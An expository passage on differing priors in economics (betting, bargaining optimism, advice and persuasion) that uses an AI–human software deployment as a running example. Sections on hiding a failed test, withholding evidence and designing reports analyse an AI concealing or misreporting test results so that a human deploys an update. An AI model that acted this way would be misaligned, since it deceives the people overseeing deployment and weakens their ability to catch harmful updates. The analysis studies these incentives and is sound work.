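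Suspicion can also shrink the range of prices at which people bet. Suppose the human thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI has read the code and knows whether the update is safe. An AI that knows will buy the ticket only if the update is safe, while one that does not know will buy it anyway, based on its prior of 0.9. By the human's estimate, the update is safe in two thirds of the cases in which the AI buys. The human should therefore ask for more than 0.67, up from 0.5. If the human put the chance that the AI knows at 75%, the minimum price would be 0.8 and the human would refuse to sell at 0.7.

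Morris showed in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* that when both bettors have private information as well as different priors, each has a middle range of odds at which they won't bet either way. Economists often attribute this reluctance to a dislike of unknown probabilities, but fear of a better-informed opponent can also produce it. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds that the direction of trade depends on the difference in priors, not the difference in what people know.

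If it is common knowledge that the AI knows the answer, the human should not sell at any price below 1. The AI's possible posteriors are then 0 and 1, so in Samet's picture its region covers the whole line and includes any prior the human might have. In *How Common Are Common Priors?*, Hellman and Samet identified every arrangement of information that guarantees a common prior in this way.

Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, asked how much less an insider could know and still prevent trade. He defined trade as people having different valuations whose exact values are common knowledge. Under one of his conditions, trade is impossible for any priors if, in some state that the common-knowledge test reaches, one trader would know for certain that the asset has its highest or lowest possible value.

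Suppose the AI would spot a fatal flaw in 10% of harmful updates. It would value the ticket at 0 if it saw the flaw and at about 0.91 if it did not, so its valuation cannot be common knowledge. But this may not prevent a bet for long. When the AI offers to buy, the human learns that the AI saw no flaw, raises their own valuation from 0.5 to only 0.53, and can still sell at 0.7. Galanis gives a similar case and concludes that his conditions prevent lasting disagreement only if they hold once people have finished learning from each other's announcements.

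Two parties may bet against each other even when their combined knowledge settles the question. In the earlier example, an update is safe only if its file format matches the server's. The AI knows the update's format, and the human knows the server's. If the human gives a match a probability of 1/3 whichever format the server uses, and the AI gives it 2/3 whichever format the update uses, both will accept a bet at 1/2. The AI buys a ticket that pays 1 if the formats match, the human sells it, and each expects to gain 1/6. They could have settled the question by telling each other the formats. Galanis has an example with this structure.

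Galanis applies the same reasoning to insider trading. If everyone knows that an employee can see a company's true value, the employee may make no profit, because nobody will trade with someone who knows that value. The harm is that the market closes and its price stops reflecting what other people know.

### Whether such bets are good

Economists usually approve of a trade that both sides want. The ticket meets that standard, but so does the middleman's deal, in which the human and the AI hand over 0.30 and get nothing in return. Their agreement is called *spurious unanimity* because they favour the deal for reasons that cannot both be right.

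Even when a bet is free to make, risk reduces the combined value that the two sides get from their money. Suppose the human and the AI each have 1 unit of money, and the value of money to each is its square root, so that losses hurt more than equal gains help. Both still want to bet, because by their own probabilities their expected values are 1.07 and 1.08, compared with 1 if they don't. But their values add up to only 1.98 if the update is safe and 1.85 if it is harmful, compared with 2 without the bet.

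Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a stricter test. Everyone involved must prefer the trade given their own beliefs, and there must be a single probability at which they would all prefer it. The ticket fails because the human gains on average only if the probability of "safe" is below 0.7, and the AI only if it is above. Ordinary insurance passes because a cautious human may be willing to pay 0.2 for cover that pays out 1 if the update is harmful, even if the chance of harm is 10%, as the AI believes, and at that chance the AI also profits on average.

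In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) judged outcomes by every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, which here means every probability from 0.5 to 0.9. One outcome counts as worse than another only if it is worse at every one of these probabilities. By this criterion, the middleman's deal is bad, and so is the ticket if money is valued by its square root. An observer can reach these verdicts without deciding whether the human or the AI is right, but this neutrality means that the criterion often gives no verdict.

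The two tests can give different results when a bet changes what people do. A human who gives the update a 0.5 probability of being safe would hold it back. Suppose the AI offers to buy three tickets at 0.7 each if the human deploys it. The human agrees, because they would get 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the update is safe and −2 + 2.1 = 0.1 if it is harmful. The AI would get 1.9 or −4.1, and expects 1.3. The deal passes the no-betting test because, at a probability of 0.9, both sides prefer it to holding back. But their combined payoff is 6p − 4, which is positive only when p exceeds 2/3, so the belief-neutral criterion cannot rank the deal against holding back. With a fourth ticket, the human would do better if the update were harmful than if it were safe, which is a poor incentive for someone whose job is to catch harmful updates.

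Defenders of such bets point out that people choose careers and found companies on beliefs that others reject, and that nobody thinks this alone is a reason to stop them. A bet also gives people a reason to investigate, and others can learn something from the resulting price. Neither criterion counts these benefits unless they appear in the payoffs. A regulator would also struggle to tell a bet from insurance, because that requires knowing why someone bought it. These are good arguments for allowing a bet between two willing parties, but they are weaker when others bear the losses. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a further welfare criterion and describes circumstances in which that criterion favours restrictions such as borrowing limits or transaction costs.

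### An AI that serves people who disagree

People who share control of an AI can also end up betting without buying any tickets. Suppose Ann and Ben jointly own an AI. Ann gives the update a 0.5 probability of being safe, and Ben gives it 0.9. Once they know whether it was safe, the AI will divide a day of engineering time between their separate projects. It could split the day equally. Or it could give Ann the whole day if the update is harmful and 20% of the day if it is safe, with the rest going to Ben. By their own probabilities, Ann expects 0.6 of a day from the second plan and Ben expects 0.72, so both prefer it to the half day they would each get from an equal split.

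Critch (2017), in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general rule. He called a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one owner, by that owner's own beliefs, without being worse for another. After observing a history h, an AI with such a policy chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁(U₁ given h) + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂(U₂ given h).

The w's are the weights the owners agreed on at the start, P₁(h) is the probability the first owner's beliefs assigned to what the AI has observed, given its actions, and E₁(U₁ given h) is how well that owner would now expect the action to serve their goals. The AI evaluates each owner's goals using that owner's beliefs, and gives more weight to the owner who predicted its observations better. Keeping the weights fixed would forgo gains that both owners wanted.

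Ann gives failing the test a probability of 0.5, and Ben gives it 0.26. If they start with equal weights, a fail moves the weights to 0.66 for Ann and 0.34 for Ben, and a pass moves them to 0.40 and 0.60. Before the test, each expects their own weight to average 0.53, because each calculates the average with their own probabilities. Both sides of the ticket expect to gain for the same reason.

If they also want the same things, as the human and the AI do in the deployment example, the AI acts as if its prior were 0.7, midway between theirs. After a failed test, its probability of "safe" is 0.37 and it holds the update back. Both numbers match the ticket's price. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, found a similar link for language models that stake money on forecasts. If the models report honestly and reinvest their winnings,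 a simple betting scheme weights them as Bayes' rule would.

Critch's rule relies on the ordinary Pareto test, which the critics of speculative trade reject. The arrangement fails their no-betting test because Ann's and Ben's expected shares of the engineering day add up to one at any single probability, so they cannot both expect more than half. The loser also gives up influence over the AI, which is a larger stake than the price of a ticket. Suppose the AI handles ten independent updates, about which Ann and Ben hold the same probabilities as before, and six prove safe. Ann had assigned that sequence about 18 times the probability that Ben had, so her weight rises to 0.95. Ben would have accepted these terms in advance because he put the chance of six or fewer safe updates at about 1%.

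## Bargaining when both sides are optimistic

People who disagree about an event can usually find a bet that both want to make. When they have to divide something, the same disagreement can prevent a deal, because each may expect to do better by holding out. Economists have blamed this optimism for strikes and trials since at least the 1930s, but it causes delay only under certain conditions.

### A lawsuit that does not settle

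Suppose a plaintiff sues for 100, and a trial would cost each side 10. The plaintiff thinks her probability of winning is 0.8, and the defendant thinks it is 0.5. The plaintiff expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a trial and will not settle for less. The defendant expects to pay 50 + 10 = 60 and will not settle for more. So they go to court, even though settling would save them 20 in total.

In general, settlement fails when

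p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂) / J,

where p₁ and p₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's probabilities that the plaintiff will win, c₁ and c₂ are their costs, and J is the award. The left-hand side is their *optimism*, the amount by which their probabilities of their own success add up to more than one. Here it is 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3, and the right-hand side is 0.2. If a trial cost each side 20, they could settle for anything between 60 and 70.

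Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, points out that, given the parties' own beliefs, going to court is the best plan available to them in this model. In effect, they pay 20 to bet on the verdict. An observer who applied any single probability to both sides would see only the loss of 20.

The parties' disagreement matters less when the court's possible awards are closer together. Suppose the judge will end up either 60% or 40% sure that the defendant is liable. The plaintiff gives the higher figure a probability of 0.8, and the defendant gives it 0.5. If the judge must award all or nothing, depending on which side is more likely to be right, this is the original case. If the judge can instead award 60 or 40, the plaintiff expects an award of 56 and the defendant expects one of 50. The gap of 6 is less than their combined costs, so they settle. Yildiz reports that Andreoni and Madoff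 found in 2007, both in theory and in experiments, that all-or-nothing rules magnify the effects of optimism. Some litigants limit the stakes themselves by agreeing before the trial on one payment if the plaintiff wins and a smaller one if the plaintiff loses.

### Bargaining over many rounds

In most negotiations, unlike in court, nobody imposes an outcome on the parties, and a party who holds out is hoping for a stronger position later. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, Yildiz studied two parties who divide a pie worth 1. In each round, chance picks one of them to make an offer, which the other accepts or rejects. Each round of delay multiplies the pie's value by a discount factor δ, less than 1. If they never agree, both get nothing.

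In this model, bargaining power is the chance of making the next offer, because whoever makes it can keep everything the other side would lose by waiting. This chance represents whatever makes a party strong in practice, such as a sympathetic mediator or a rising market.

Suppose Ann thinks she has a 0.8 chance of making the offer in each round, and Ben thinks he has a 0.5 chance. Their optimism y is 0.3, as in the lawsuit. Each knows the other's probability, neither revises their own as the rounds pass, and δ is 0.9.

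In the last round, whoever makes the offer takes the whole pie, because the other side gets nothing by refusing. Before chance picks the proposer, Ann therefore expects 0.8 of the pie and Ben expects 0.5. Yildiz calls the total, 1.3, the *perceived size of the pie*. One round earlier, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 to the two of them together, but there is only 1 to divide, so in a two-round game they cannot agree until the second round.

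The same reasoning works for any number of rounds. Let S be the perceived size of the pie in one round and S′ its perceived size in the next.

- If δS′ is more than 1, no offer can satisfy both sides. They wait, so S = δS′.
- If δS′ is at most 1, the proposer offers the other side exactly what waiting is worth to them. The proposer gets their own value of waiting plus the amount that delay would have destroyed, 1 − δS′. Ann expects to receive this extra amount with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.5, so

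S = δS′ + (1 + y)(1 − δS′) = 1 + y(1 − δS′).

| Rounds left, including this one | Combined value of waiting | Deal in this round? | Perceived size of the pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1.300 |
| 2 | 1.170 | No | 1.170 |
| 3 | 1.053 | No | 1.053 |
| 4 | 0.948 | Yes | 1.016 |
| 5 | 0.914 | Yes | 1.026 |
| 6 | 0.923 | Yes | 1.023 |
| Very many | 0.921 | Yes | 1.024 |

With two or three rounds, Ann and Ben hold out until the last. With four or more, they agree at once. Over a long horizon, S settles at the value for which S = S′, which is

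S = (1 + y) / (1 + yδ).

Waiting one round for this is worth (δ + yδ) / (1 + yδ), which is less than 1 because δ is less than 1. So they never gain by waiting.

Yildiz proved this *immediate agreement theorem* without assuming that optimism is constant. If two parties will remain optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately, however optimistic they are. They also agree immediately if their optimism never falls by more than (1 − δ)/δ from one round to the next.

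The reason is that optimism about making an offer matters only as much as a player gains by making it. In the last round, the player who makes the offer gets the whole pie. With many rounds left, either player can refuse a poor offer, and both will hold out for more because they are optimistic about later rounds. Making the offer therefore brings Ann only about 0.08 more than waiting would. If the two players overestimate their chances of making the offer by a total of 0.3, their combined expectations rise by only 0.024, while they lose 0.1 from a round of delay.

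Ann still gets a larger share because she is confident. If she makes the first offer, she keeps 0.65 of the pie, compared with 0.55 if she had put her chances at 0.5. If a party's beliefs were hidden, that party would therefore have a reason to feign optimism, and the other side would have a reason to test it by refusing offers. This can't happen under the theorem, which assumes that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge.

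### Deadlines

The first three rows of the table show the *deadline effect*, in which parties settle only at the last moment. They wait k rounds for a deadline if δᵏ(1 + y) is greater than 1, so the delay can destroy up to y/(1 + y) of the pie. This is 23% for Ann and Ben, and it would be almost half if each side were certain of making the last offer.

This delay, unlike the trial, is wasteful even by the parties' own beliefs. With three rounds left, Ann values waiting at 0.65 and Ben values it at 0.41. Both would prefer a contract that gave the whole pie to whoever is randomly picked in the next round, which Ann values at 0.72 and Ben at 0.45. But in the model they can offer only fixed shares.

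Other events can have the same effect as a deadline. Simsek and Yildiz's *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* finds that optimistic parties delay agreement when they expect bargaining power to become more durable, as it does after an election. Vasserman and Yildiz's *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (2018) returns to the lawsuit and adds public information about the case that can arrive before the trial. The parties settle as soon as it arrives. If none arrives, they may settle immediately, on a particular date before the deadline, or at the deadline, depending on how optimistic they are.

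But a last-minute settlement does not prove that the bargainers were optimistic. Wittbrodt (2025), in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, produced the same pattern with bargainers who lose track of time and may reject a final offer because they do not realize it is final.

### Waiting to persuade

Now suppose that Ann and Ben learn from seeing who makes each offer. In Yildiz (2004), *Waiting to Persuade*, each party starts as if they had already seen some number of offers. Suppose that number is ten, and that Ann starts as if she had made eight of them, while Ben starts as if Ann had made five. After t rounds in which Ann has made m offers, Ann puts her probability of making any later offer at (8 + m)/(10 + t), and Ben puts it at (5 + m)/(10 + t). Their optimism is the difference, 3/(10 + t), which starts at 0.3 and shrinks with every round.

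Each expects the coming rounds to prove them right and persuade the other, since people expect shared evidence to favour their own view. If δ is 0.99, they go five rounds without settling and agree in the sixth, having lost about 5% of the pie. Both know from the beginning when they will agree, but not on what terms. Ann enters the sixth round expecting 0.67 of the pie if she has made four of the first five offers, as she expected to, but only 0.56 if she has made two.

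Ann and Ben settle because learning slows down, even though they still disagree. Their optimism in the sixth round is 0.2, and by Yildiz's measure it would take nearly 300 rounds to become negligible. The timing of a settlement depends on how much optimism falls per round compared with the loss from waiting, (1 − δ)/δ. The parties hold out while the fall is more than twice this loss, and they settle by the time it drops below the loss. If Ann and Ben held the same initial probabilities ten times as firmly, as if they had seen a hundred offers, they would agree at once, because neither could hope to change the other's mind. Yildiz calculates that waiting to persuade can use up about 17% of the pie.

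Yasutora Watanabe applied a similar model to medical malpractice cases filed in Florida between 1985 and 1999. Yildiz reports that, according to the estimates, plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning in court at 0.96 on average, while defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 0.30. The estimated true rate was 0.50. The model predicted an average delay of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, close to the actual 7.4. Watanabe inferred these beliefs by fitting the model to the parties' behaviour rather than by asking them, so the estimates would overstate their optimism if something else caused part of the delay.

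### More parties, growing pies and ways out

Persistent optimism can also cause delay when more than two parties must agree. The formula for S implies that each step back from the deadline multiplies the distance between S and its long-run value by −yδ, so S swings above and below that value. The swings die out with two parties because y cannot exceed 1, but y can reach 2 with three parties. Ali (2006), in *Waiting to settle*, showed that if yδ is greater than 1, the swings almost always grow until waiting becomes worth more than the pie.

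In one of Ali's examples, three people have five rounds, δ is 0.57, and each is certain of making every offer. Working back from the last round, the perceived size of the pie is 3.00, 1.71, 1.05 and then 1.80. In the first round, waiting is worth 0.57 × 1.80 = 1.03, more than the whole pie, so they don't agree until the second round and lose 43% of the pie. Each holds out because they expect to make the second-round offer and keep 60% of what is left. In longer games, rounds in which a deal is possible alternate with rounds in which it is not. In Ali's simulations, delay destroys between 10% and 88% of the pie, but the highest figure comes from a single round in which the pie loses 88% of its value.

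Delay can return with only two parties if the pie may grow. Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, gives such a case, illustrated here with invented numbers. The pie is worth 0.4 now and has an even chance of growing to 1 in each later round, while δ is 0.5. A single owner would take the 0.4, because waiting is worth only 0.33. If two people bargain over the pie and each is certain of making every offer, each values waiting at 0.22. Together that is 0.44, which is more than the 0.4 available now, so they wait.

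In both Ali's and Ortner's models, the loss shrinks towards zero as the parties make offers more often. When the interval between offers is short, a party gains little from making any particular offer, so it has little to be optimistic about.

The theorem also does not cover optimism about what a party can get without the other's consent. Suppose Ann and Ben each expect to be able to leave with 0.6 in the next round, whether or not the other agrees. With δ at 0.9, each needs 0.54 to settle now. That adds up to 1.08, more than the 1 they have to divide, and a longer horizon does not help. The plaintiff's optimism about the trial is of this kind, since the judge can order payment without the defendant's consent.

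### Whether the parties could know each other's strategies

In an equilibrium of these models, each party correctly predicts the other's strategy, but the two disagree about who will make the next offer. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, objected that this combination is hard to explain if people learn to play by experience. If Ann had watched enough negotiations to learn how Ben bargains, she would also have seen how often each side gets to make an offer. Ben would have seen this too, so their probabilities should match.

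The players might have seen too little to learn those frequencies. But then they may also have seen too little to learn each other's strategies. If they kept mistaken beliefs about those strategies, many outcomes besides the usual equilibrium could occur. Dekel and colleagues did not conclude that modellers should assume a common prior. They granted that people who find an equilibrium by reasoning might sensibly have different priors, but doubted that reasoning is usually enough to find one, particularly when a game has several equilibria.

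Yildiz replied that in his bargaining game, common knowledge of rationality and of each other's probabilities is enough to leave a single equilibrium outcome, even without experience of earlier negotiations. In the last round, a rational party accepts anything better than nothing, so the proposer can take the whole pie. Knowing this, each party can work out in the round before what waiting is worth, and so on back to the start. Ortner gives the same defence for the game with a growing pie.

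The reasoning can take many steps. Yildiz notes that if there is no last round, k levels of "I know that you know that we are rational" determine each party's payoff only to within δᵏ. When δ is 0.9, it takes 22 levels to determine the payoff to within a tenth of the pie. Ali accepts that people do not literally bargain this way and treats the model as a metaphor for stalemates and moments ripe for agreement. The defence also fails when three or more patient parties bargain with no final round, because any division of the pie can then be an equilibrium, as Ali shows.

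Anyone who defends this account must also explain why experience has not already brought the two sides' probabilities together. Yildiz argues that the events that matter in a negotiation are often unique. Both sides may know how often a judge rules for defendants and still disagree about a particular case because the plaintiff considers it special. Unique events are a plausible source of different priors, but they also make it harder for each side to know the other's probability, which the account assumes each side knows.

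### AI systems that bargain for different principals

Suppose two companies, the *principals*, each deploy an AI system to negotiate on their behalf. They agree that the AIs should seek the highest combined profit, and that each AI may retaliate if the other departs from this goal. The AIs can still come into conflict if their priors differ. Many priors are reasonable, and there is no particular reason for separately trained AIs to have the same one. Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems call this the *prior selection problem*.

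For example, suppose the decision is whether to deploy the software update after the failed test, and the payoffs are the companies' combined profit. One AI has the human's prior of 0.5 and the other has the original AI's prior of 0.9. The first AI expects deployment to lose 1.40, while the second expects it to gain 0.08. If the second AI deploys, the first may conclude that the second has abandoned the agreed goal and retaliate, although both were pursuing that goal.

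The damage can be worse when the AIs also have separate interests and can make threats. Suppose one AI demands 40 and threatens to cause 100 of damage, but might not be committed to carrying out the threat. The target does better to give in if it thinks the probability of commitment is above 0.4. If the AIs share a prior and both know it, a committed AI makes the threat only when the target will give in, so nobody suffers the damage. But if the threatening AI thinks the target's probability is 0.6 when it is really 0.2, it makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatening AI causes the damage if it is committed.

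Yildiz's theorem implies that conflicting priors need not delay a deal if optimism persists, a condition that could well hold for AIs. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate one another and privately estimate their chances of winning. The average estimate was 73% at the start and 83% by the end, so optimism rose from 0.46 to 0.67. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate still rose to 57%. The models date from early 2025 or before, and debating differs from bargaining, but the experiment shows that two AI systems can remain optimistic while hearing each other's arguments.

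The condition that neither side learns about its bargaining power is less likely to hold. A model with fixed weights starts every negotiation with the same prior, but it can still revise its beliefs as it reads the other side's offers. If each AI expects the other to change its mind, both have a reason to wait.

Common knowledge of each other's beliefs is the least likely condition to hold. A company cannot easily read the prior of another company's neural network, and the probability it outputs may be a bluff. Letting each side test a copy of the other's AI would help, but it would also give the companies a reason to build overconfident AIs. Yildiz notes that if each side could choose its beliefs and the other could observe them, extreme optimism on both sides would be an equilibrium. If both AIs assigned probability 1 to making every offer and δ were 0.9, the first to make an offer would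 get 0.53 of the pie. With accurate probabilities of 0.5 each, it would get 0.55, so distorting both AIs' beliefs would barely change the result.

AIs can exchange offers very quickly, which would remove most of the delay that Ali and Ortner found. The deadline effect would remain, because the right to make the last offer is still worth the whole pie.

Yildiz's theorem concerns parties who can compensate each other with a larger share, so it would not settle the dispute over the update even if all of Yildiz's conditions held. Two AIs that care only about combined profit have no separate shares to trade, so neither can offer the other anything to make up for a decision the other expects to be harmful.

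## Taking advice from someone with a different prior

Two parties who want the same outcome have nothing to trade when they disagree about how to reach it, but one can still advise the other. An adviser's stated probability combines evidence with the adviser's prior, so a listener with a different prior needs to separate the two.

### Reading an honest report

Suppose only the AI sees the test result in the deployment example, and it truthfully tells the human that its probability of "safe" is now 0.692. The human knows that the AI started at 0.9, so the human can infer the test result from the change.

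1. A probability of 0.692 is odds of 9 to 4.
2. Dividing by the AI's prior odds of 9 to 1 leaves 1/4, the likelihood ratio of whatever the AI saw. A failed test has this ratio, while a pass would have left 4.
3. Multiplying the human's prior odds of 1 to 1 by 1/4 gives 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2.

The AI's report should therefore lead the human to hold the update back, even though the AI itself would deploy it. The reported 0.692 is bad news because it is below the AI's prior probability, although it is above the human's. A human who adopted 0.692 would deploy, at an expected loss of 1.40 by their own prior. Averaging it with their own 0.5 would give about 0.6, which would raise their probability after a failed test.

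The same conversion works with any number of states. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, give the formula

q_H(s) = q_A(s) × r(s) / Σ q_A(t) × r(t), with r(s) = p_H(s) / p_A(s),

where p_H and p_A are the two priors, q_H and q_A are the posteriors, and the sum runs over all states t. The human does not need to know which test the AI ran or how it came out. But both must consider the same states possible, and they must agree on how likely each result is in each state. If they disagree about how the test works, the human needs to know the result itself.

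Dividing out the AI's prior also discards any evidence behind it, such as incident reports in its training data, which the human should keep.

### When the adviser's prior is unknown

Now suppose the human thinks the AI's prior is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.36. A report of 0.692 could come from the higher prior and a fail, or from the lower prior and a pass. These two possibilities cancel out exactly, so the human stays at 0.5 even though the AI is honest and informed.

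Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, measured this problem for people who estimate a quantity, such as the damage an update would do. Each adviser combines a private measurement with a prior average that others can only guess at. Once the listener has adjusted for the weight the adviser gives to the measurement, the opinion is equivalent to a measurement with an error variance of

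1/π + 1/(π²v).

Here π is the adviser's expertise (the precision of their measurement), and v is how precisely the listener knows the adviser's prior. The first term is the adviser's own error. The second comes from the listener's uncertainty about that prior, which matters less when the adviser has good evidence and so relies less on the prior.

A listener may therefore do better with a less expert adviser whose views are familiar. For example, if a generalist has π = 1 and v = 10, and a specialist has π = 2 and v = 0.25, the error variance is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 for the generalist's opinion and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the specialist's.

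Hearing an opinion also teaches the listener about the adviser's prior, particularly if the listener has good information of their own. If the listener's own expertise is 1, consulting the specialist once would raise v to 0.5 and cut the specialist's error variance to 1.0, below the generalist's. But a listener who thinks only about today's question consults the generalist and never learns about the specialist's prior. Sethi and Yildiz proved that when people initially know little about each other's priors, each tends to settle on a few familiar experts and ignore better-informed strangers. The population can split into groups that consult only their own members. If people initially know enough about each other's priors, everyone eventually consults whoever knows most.

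The same trap could affect people who use AI. When a company replaces a model with a more capable one, π rises but v may fall, because users don't yet know how the new model leans. They may also be slow to learn this. Listeners in the theory learn from opinions alone, but the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggest that people learn how reliable an AI assistant is only when they find out the right answers.

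Further conversation helps less than it does under a common prior. In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz model people who repeatedly announce their estimates without knowing each other's priors. If the priors are statistically independent, all the useful information comes out in the first round, because anyone can calculate the later announcements from the first ones. Two people may then keep disagreeing even if their priors are identical, since neither knows that they are.

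If the priors are correlated, a second round of announcements usually reveals everything. Each person's prior then shapes their guess about the other's prior, so their reaction to the other's first announcement reveals their own. Any correlation is enough in theory, but a weak one would help only people who announced exact numbers and drew exact inferences from them.

### Hiding a failed test

An AI can have a reason to mislead a human even when they share the same payoffs. After a fail, the AI still expects to gain 0.077 from deploying, while a human who learns of the fail will hold the update back. By its own probabilities, the AI does better if it hides the result and the human deploys.

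Silence would not get the human in the example to deploy the update, because they hold it back at 0.5. The AI would have to pretend that the test had passed by reporting 0.973. Suppose the human starts at 0.7 instead, just above the threshold for deploying. Seeing a fail would lower their probability to 0.37, but if the AI hides the fail and they suspect nothing, they stay at 0.7 and deploy. The AI expects to gain 0.077 by keeping quiet, while deploying has an expected loss of about 0.9 at the human's probability of 0.37.

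A human who understands this will treat silence as a bad sign. How bad a sign it is depends on how often the AI has a result to hide. With these numbers, the human should refuse to deploy if the AI is silent and they think there is more than a 23% chance that it has run the test. They will then also refuse when the AI has no result, because it cannot prove that it is hiding nothing.

### Advisers who must look for evidence

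*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) examines how a difference in priors affects an adviser's willingness to look for evidence. In the model, a decision maker tries to choose a number, such as how much server capacity to buy, that matches an unknown quantity, such as demand. Both the adviser and the decision maker want to minimize the squared error. Their priors are normal distributions with the same variance but different means, and each knows the other's prior.

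The adviser decides how hard to look for a noisy measurement of demand. More effort raises the probability p of finding one but costs the adviser more. The decision maker cannot see the adviser's effort. The adviser can show a measurement or withhold it, but cannot forge one.

Suppose the human expects demand of 0, measured from some baseline, and the AI expects 10. Both priors have a standard deviation of 10, and the measurement is precise enough that each gives it a weight of 0.8 and their prior a weight of 0.2. If the measurement is s, the human chooses 0.8s and the AI would prefer 0.8s + 2. The measurement shrinks their disagreement from 10 to 2.

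The AI withholds a measurement when the human's choice without it is closer to what the AI prefers than the human's choice after hearing it. If the human would choose 0 when told nothing, the AI would withhold measurements between −5 and 0. For example, if the measurement were −2.5, the AI would prefer 0, but the human would choose −2 after hearing it. The AI would still disclose −10, because the human would then choose −8, which is closer than 0 to the AI's preferred −6.

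The human expects the AI to leave some low measurements unreported, so the human chooses a number below 0 when the AI reports nothing. Che and Kartik call this the *prejudicial effect*. It grows with the human's confidence that the AI has found something. Silence lowers the human's choice by about 0.3 if the human puts p at 0.5, and by about 2.7 if the human puts it at 0.9.

An adviser who disagrees therefore has more reasons to look for evidence than one who shares the human's opinion.

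- *Reducing uncertainty.* A measurement cuts the variance of demand from 100 to 20, a gain of 80. A like-minded adviser gains only this.
- *Persuasion.* Without evidence, the AI thinks the human's choice is off by 10 on average, and with evidence by only 2. The extra gain is 10² − 2² = 96. The AI expects evidence to move the human towards its own view, as each side does when they share evidence.
- *Avoiding prejudice.* If silence leads the human to choose −2.7, an AI with something to show avoids that penalty, which is worth about another 61.

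The AI gains roughly three times as much from finding a measurement as a like-minded adviser would. Che and Kartik proved that an adviser's effort always rises with the difference of opinion. But as the difference grows, the adviser also discloses less of what it finds.

They also proved that the decision maker should pick an adviser whose opinion differs at least somewhat from their own. When the difference is small, halving it cuts the persuasion motive to a quarter and the loss from withheld evidence to about an eighth, so the adviser's extra effort outweighs the loss when the difference is small enough. Even the large difference in the example does little harm. With p at 0.9, the human loses about 1.4 on average from withholding, less than they would gain from a two-point rise in the AI's chance of finding a measurement.

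An adviser with different preferences doesn't offer the same advantage. Suppose an AI has the human's prior but always wants 2 more units of capacity than the human. For any given p and response to silence, it will withhold the same measurements as before. But it has no persuasion motive, because it doesn't expect evidence to move the human in its direction. If everyone can see the result, it tries no harder than a like-minded adviser.

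A preference can also cancel the effect of an opinion. If the AI that expects demand of 10 also prefers 2 units less than the human for any known demand, the two want the same choice after any measurement. The AI would disclose everything and still want to persuade the human. A decision maker would be unlikely to find a human adviser with this combination of opinion and preference, but a developer could try to build it into an AI's objective.

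How far these results apply to AI depends on what the human can observe. If a complete log shows every search the AI ran and what it found, the AI can't withhold anything, and the human knows what its silence means. The AI still has a motive to persuade, so a larger difference of opinion makes it work harder without making it disclose less. The model assumes that an adviser can withhold evidence but not fabricate it, so it doesn't cover an AI that can fabricate evidence. The benefit also depends on the human keeping the decision, because delegating it can weaken the adviser's effort.

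### Advisers who design the test

An adviser may also choose which test to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow studied a sender who designs a test to influence a receiver. The receiver knows the design and sees the result. Because the two share a prior, both expect the receiver's probabilities to stay the same on average, whatever the test. A sender who wants the receiver's action to be as high as possible can gain only if the action is not proportional to those probabilities, for example because the receiver acts only above a threshold.

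Alonso and Câmara showed that different priors give the sender another way to gain. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new policy, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from the policy.

| Benefit of the policy | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7, and the politician expects only 1.1. Under the politician's probabilities, a test that revealed the exact benefit would lower the average effort to 1.1, so running no test might seem best.

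But the politician can do better with a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5. If it is not, the bureaucrat compares 1 with 2, finds 2 five times as likely, and raises his effort to 1.83. The politician gives this outcome a probability of 0.9, so she expects an average effort of

0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8.

The bureaucrat gives the same outcome a probability of only 0.6 and expects his effort to average 1.7, as before. In effect, the politician is betting on the test result at odds she considers favourable.

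Alonso and Câmara proved that a sender can gain by choosing which experiment the receiver sees. This holds for almost every pair of priors if there are at least three states, the receiver's action depends only on the expected value of some quantity, and the sender's payoff changes smoothly with that action. The sender can gain even when the two have completely opposed interests. With three or more states, the sender can nearly always find results that raise the receiver's action and that the sender considers more likely than the receiver does.

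With two states, such results may not exist. Suppose the policy's benefit could only be 1 or 2. Any result that raised the bureaucrat's effort would be evidence that the benefit is 2. The politician considers this less likely than he does, so she would expect too few results that raise his effort to benefit from any test.

The theorem does not cover yes-or-no decisions such as whether to deploy, but different priors can distort a test there too. Suppose the AI runs the test from the original example and reports "green" or "red" by a rule that the human knows. If green always means a pass and red a fail, the test is worth 0.68 to the AI and 0.2 to the human, as before. Now suppose the AI also reports two out of seven fails as green. A green report then raises the human's probability to exactly 2/3, just enough to deploy. By the AI's own estimate, its expected payoff rises by only 0.006, to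 0.686, while the human's falls to 0. The AI has this incentive even though it wants the same outcomes as the human. If they also shared a prior, it would have no reason to make its reports less informative.

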